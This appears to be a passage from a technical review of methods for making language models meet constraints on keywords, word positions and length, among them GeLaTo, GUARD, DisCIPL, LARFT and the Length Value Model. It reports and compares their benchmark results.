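An HMM has to store all its information about the text so far in its current state. With 4,096 states, that is at most 12 bits, since 2¹² is 4,096. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* illustrates the problem with the phrase "they fired the coach after just one". The next word could well be "season" or "game", but both are less likely if "employee" replaces "coach". A standard HMM made almost the same predictions for both phrases.

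The paper's own method, LTLA, adds a small layer that estimates the probability of each hidden state from the activations GPT-2 has already computed for the text. The HMM then predicts the continuation from those states as before. Its table does not depend on the text so far, so the software can compute it once and reuse it at every step.

Both versions included all the keywords in every CommonGen sentence, but LTLA raised the BLEU-4 score from 29.0 to 32.1. In a test of avoiding toxic language, LTLA added 14% to generation time, but that figure may not hold for keywords, which require a different table.

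### Training a model, then filtering its texts

Rejection sampling generates whole texts and discards those that don't meet the constraint, so it is slow when few pass. Kim and colleagues had Google's Gemma 2B generate 30-token texts without a prompt, and only one in 435 contained the string "amazing". Their method, GUARD, first trains the model to meet the constraint more often, then discards the texts that still fail.

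The aim is to stay close to the gold model, the original model restricted to valid texts. Kim and colleagues prove that

distance of the trained model from the gold model = distance of the filtered texts from the gold model + log(average number of attempts)

where the distances are Kullback-Leibler divergences. Neither term on the right can be negative. Training that brings the model closer to the gold model therefore limits both the distortion and the number of attempts.

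After GUARD's training, 41.6% of Gemma's texts contained "amazing", so an accepted text took 2.4 attempts on average. The training used 800,000 samples, so it would reduce the total number of samples only after about 1,850 accepted texts. GUARD would need new training for a different keyword, whereas GeLaTo can reuse its HMM.

Asking for "amazing" in the prompt also raised the pass rate greatly, but it changed the texts more. The word clustered near the beginning, and the texts were more alike. In a second experiment, GPT-2 had to continue a story with a negative opening so that its last sentence was highly positive. GUARD raised the pass rate from 0.5% to 30.6%. When the prompt asked for the positive ending, the stories turned positive earlier and more abruptly than those of the gold model. A prompt can thus make a model meet a constraint on the ending by changing the whole text, and the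 checker does not detect that change.

### Search programs written by a language model

*Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between a large and a small model. In its method, DisCIPL, GPT-4o reads a COLLIE prompt and writes a short Python program that controls Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that writes the text.

One prompt requires an 18-word sentence in which word 4 is "Glasgow", word 8 is "in" and word 11 is "and". A program for it can work like this:

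1. It starts several copies of the sentence, up to 32 in the sentence tests.
2. In each copy, Llama writes three words and the program inserts "Glasgow".
3. The program multiplies the weight of each copy by the probability that Llama gave to "Glasgow" at that point. "The students at" makes the word fairly likely, while "The big brown" makes it very unlikely.
4. It drops copies with low weights, duplicates those with high weights, and continues to the next fixed word.
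5. After word 18, it picks one of the remaining copies at random, favouring those with higher weights.

This procedure, called sequential Monte Carlo, would also help with the ten-word sentence about the beach. Llama would give "beach" a low probability after "On the soft sand lay an", so the program would probably drop that copy and keep one with "a".

The table gives the percentage of outputs that passed. The last two models wrote their answers without a program.

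| COLLIE task | Llama 3.2 1B alone | Llama with program | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with an exact number of characters | 0 | 84 | 7 | 84 |
| Sentence with given words at given places | 0 | 81 | 3 | 98 |
| Sentence with a limit on word length | 0 | 86 | 21 | 100 |
| Sentence that includes given words | 27 | 53 | 96 | 100 |
| Paragraph whose sentences begin with a given word | 88 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
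| Paragraph without certain words | 68 | 78 | 91 | 100 |
| Paragraph with a range for sentence length | 10 | 65 | 87 | 94 |
| Paragraph with a minimum sentence length | 24 | 83 | 74 | 100 |
| Paragraph whose sentences end in given words | 0 | 20 | 51 | 83 |

GPT-4o placed words correctly in 3% of its own sentences, while Llama, guided by programs that GPT-4o wrote, did so in 81%. GPT-4o had seen example programs for other COLLIE tasks, but not for this one. It therefore probably didn't fail because it misunderstood the instruction.

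The paper's overall scores put DisCIPL slightly ahead of GPT-4o on paragraphs, 88% to 87%. These scores match a calculation that gives more weight to tasks with fewer prompts. The task that requires sentences to begin with a given word has only nine prompts but makes up more than half of the paragraph score. If every task counts equally, GPT-4o leads on paragraphs, 80% to 69%, and DisCIPL leads on sentences, 76% to 32%.

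### What the search adds, and where it fails

The researchers also ran the programs without step 4, so that every copy continued to the end. On the task with words at given places, 87% of outputs passed, slightly more than before. But GPT-4o mini's rating of their coherence, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 4.7 to 3.5. Inserting the words at the right places is enough to pass the check, and dropping unpromising copies makes the sentence more coherent.

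Even with step 4, the sentences were less coherent than those from o1 (6.5) or from Llama alone (6.6), whose sentences all failed. A third version let Llama write whole sentences and checked them only afterwards. None of them had the words in the right places, so even a correct checker did not help.

Dropping copies can also lower the pass rate. When a sentence only had to include certain words, GPT-4o usually wrote programs that compared copies after every word. Llama scored the copies under a general prompt that did not mention the required words, so copies containing these words often got low weights and were dropped. With more than eight copies, the pass rate fell as the number of copies grew. Comparing copies only after a required word had appeared would avoid this problem.

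Many other failures came from programming errors. For a 102-character sentence, one program stopped Llama at 102 characters and then added a punctuation mark, which made the sentence one character too long. Another program was supposed to end a sentence at "Oxford", but it converted each of Llama's words to lowercase before comparing it with the capitalized target, so it never found a match and kept writing until the output limit. In a separate test, GPT-4o could copy programs written by people, which raised the pass rate for paragraphs with fixed sentence endings from 20% to 56%.

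DisCIPL also did well on a poem of eight lines with eight words each. It succeeded in 70% of ten runs, compared with 90% for o1 and 1% for GPT-4o. But on a grant proposal with a word-count range and forbidden words, DisCIPL passed only 20% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4o.

The small model keeps costs down even though it writes many copies. According to the MIT EECS article *Enabling small language models to solve complex reasoning tasks*, DisCIPL's reasoning was 40.1% shorter than o1's and its cost was 80.2% lower. The program is shorter than o1's written reasoning, and the small models cost 1,000 to 10,000 times less per token.

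### Training with a reward for length

A decoder has to intervene in every text, while training can change what a model writes without any help. *LARFT* aims to close the gap between knowing a length and producing it. Its researchers trained four models on 8,732 tasks with targets of 10 to 4,000 words. Each model wrote four answers to a task and got a reward for each:

reward = 1 − |length − target| / target, but never less than 0

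The training made answers with an above-average reward more probable. At the same time, the model learned to count the words in its own answers, using correct counts from a program. Answers of the wrong length were just as useful for learning to count as those of the right length. The counting task's weight was highest at the start and fell gradually to zero.

The table shows LIFEBench scores for "equal to" instructions, excluding the longest targets. The last column gives the average size of the deviation from the target.

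| Model | Original score | Length reward only | LARFT | Deviation, original → LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 39% → 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 | 31% → 11% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 | 45% → 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 | 41% → 13% |

Counting practice thus added 6 to 12 points to the gain from the length reward. Changing its weight gradually also helped, as Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.6 with the gradual change and 73.4 with a constant weight.

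Training on finished examples worked much worse. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on texts written by another model, with matching length instructions, all four LIFEBench scores fell, and Qwen2.5 7B dropped from 53.8 to 30.1. They suspect that a model can't learn where the limit is from good examples alone. This could help explain why fine-tuning on correct answers barely improved performance on CTGBench's global constraints. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, compares better and worse attempts at the same task.

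The reward is almost as high for a close length as for an exact one. For a target of 100 words, a 99-word answer earns 0.99, so the model gains little by adding the last word. Training with a larger bonus for exact matches would better test whether these models can learn to hit exact lengths.

LARFT also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.5% to 74.5%, although the paper's text gives 2.02 points as the largest drop on such general tests. The length reward alone lowered the score by about the same amount, so the counting task probably did not cause the decline.

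### Predicting the number of tokens left

*Length Value Model* leaves the writing model unchanged and trains a second model to predict how much text is still to come. To create training data, Zhang and colleagues sampled complete answers and went back through them. At every token, the number of tokens left was then known. The second model does not predict this number *n* directly, but the value

−(1 − γⁿ)

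where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, the value is −0.01 with one token left, −0.10 with ten and −0.63 with 100. The values always stay between −1 and 0, which makes training easier when some texts are thousands of times longer than others.

To reach an exact length, the software takes the most likely next tokens and uses the second model to predict the value after each one. It then chooses the token whose predicted value is closest to the value for the number of tokens still needed. GeLaTo uses an HMM to look ahead for keywords in much the same way. However, one predicted value does not show how certain the length is. A text that will probably continue for about 50 tokens could have a similar value to one that will stop either very soon or much later.

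Zhang and colleagues tested the method on their token-based version of LIFEBench. Qwen2.5 3B's score rose from 25.6 to 62.6 with a second model of 1.5 billion parameters. The table compares methods on Qwen2.5 7B. A pass is one round of writing or revising.

| Method | Passes | Length score | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 1 | 30.9 | 71% |
| Countdown in the text | 1 | 28.8 | 141% |
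| Best of eight answers | 8 | 58.1 | 29% |
| Length Value Model | 1 | 64.8 | 44% |
| Token counts between segments | 8 | 66.6 | 16% |
| Repeated revision | 8 | 71.3 | 14% |
| Repeated revision with Length Value Model | 8 | 83.6 | 6% |

Xie and Lee's countdown, which worked well for words, may have failed here because models cannot easily see where their tokens begin and end.

The software needs enough candidate tokens to choose from at each step. The length score was 29.3 with one candidate and 72.1 with 128. Some of those 128 tokens may be much less natural, however, and the length score does not measure the quality of the text. Scoring candidates at every step made generation 4.55 times slower. Skipping steps where the writing model already gave one token a fairly high probability reduced the slowdown to 1.9 times.

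A gentler version of the method mostly follows the original probabilities but favours tokens that lead to shorter texts. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 3B solved about 63% of problems at an average length of about 200 tokens. With long answers cut off to reach the same average, it solved about 6%. The original model could therefore already write short, correct solutions, but ordinary sampling often produced longer ones.

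### Filling in many positions at once

A diffusion language model doesn't have to write from left to right. In a common version, the text begins as a row of blank positions, often called a canvas. The model predicts a token for every blank, the software keeps some of the predictions, and the model uses them to predict the remaining blanks again. Some versions can also replace tokens they have already written.

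For the ten-word sentence about the beach, the software could put "soft", "beach" and "math" on the canvas first. The noun would then already be in place when the model filled in the article before "beach", so the model could avoid "an". But each position on the canvas holds a token, not a word, so if one of the earlier words took two tokens, "beach" would no longer be word 7.

A canvas of fixed size makes an exact number of tokens easy, because the model's input shows from the start where the text has to end. An exact number of words or characters is harder, because a canvas of 30 tokens might hold 20 words or 28, depending on which words it contains. If the canvas is longer than the text, the model has to fill the rest with end-of-text tokens, so it still has to predict where the text stops. If the canvas is too short, the text may not fit.

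*Diffinity* (2026) reports that 68% to 96% of outputs met their constraints in tests with 180 regular expressions, which are patterns that describe permitted strings of characters. A mask can enforce such a pattern in left-to-right writing if the text has enough room to reach a permitted ending, so these rates are not evidence that diffusion models comply better than left-to-right models.

To isolate the effect of writing order, an experiment would need to compare two models of similar size and training, with the same help from the decoder. Many experiments change several of these factors at once. Diffusion-LM, an early diffusion language model from 2022, used separate classifiers to steer its text towards the constraints, so its results combine the effects of writing order and guidance.

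GeLaTo was also compared with InsNet, another model with a flexible writing order. InsNet starts with the keywords and repeatedly inserts words between them, so its sentences always contain the keywords. On CommonGen, both included all the keywords 100% of the time, but InsNet scored 18.7 on BLEU-4 and GeLaTo scored 30.3. Starting with the required words was therefore not enough to match the quality of a left-to-right model with good guidance. This comparison doesn't isolate the order of writing either, because GeLaTo used GPT-2 large and InsNet did not.
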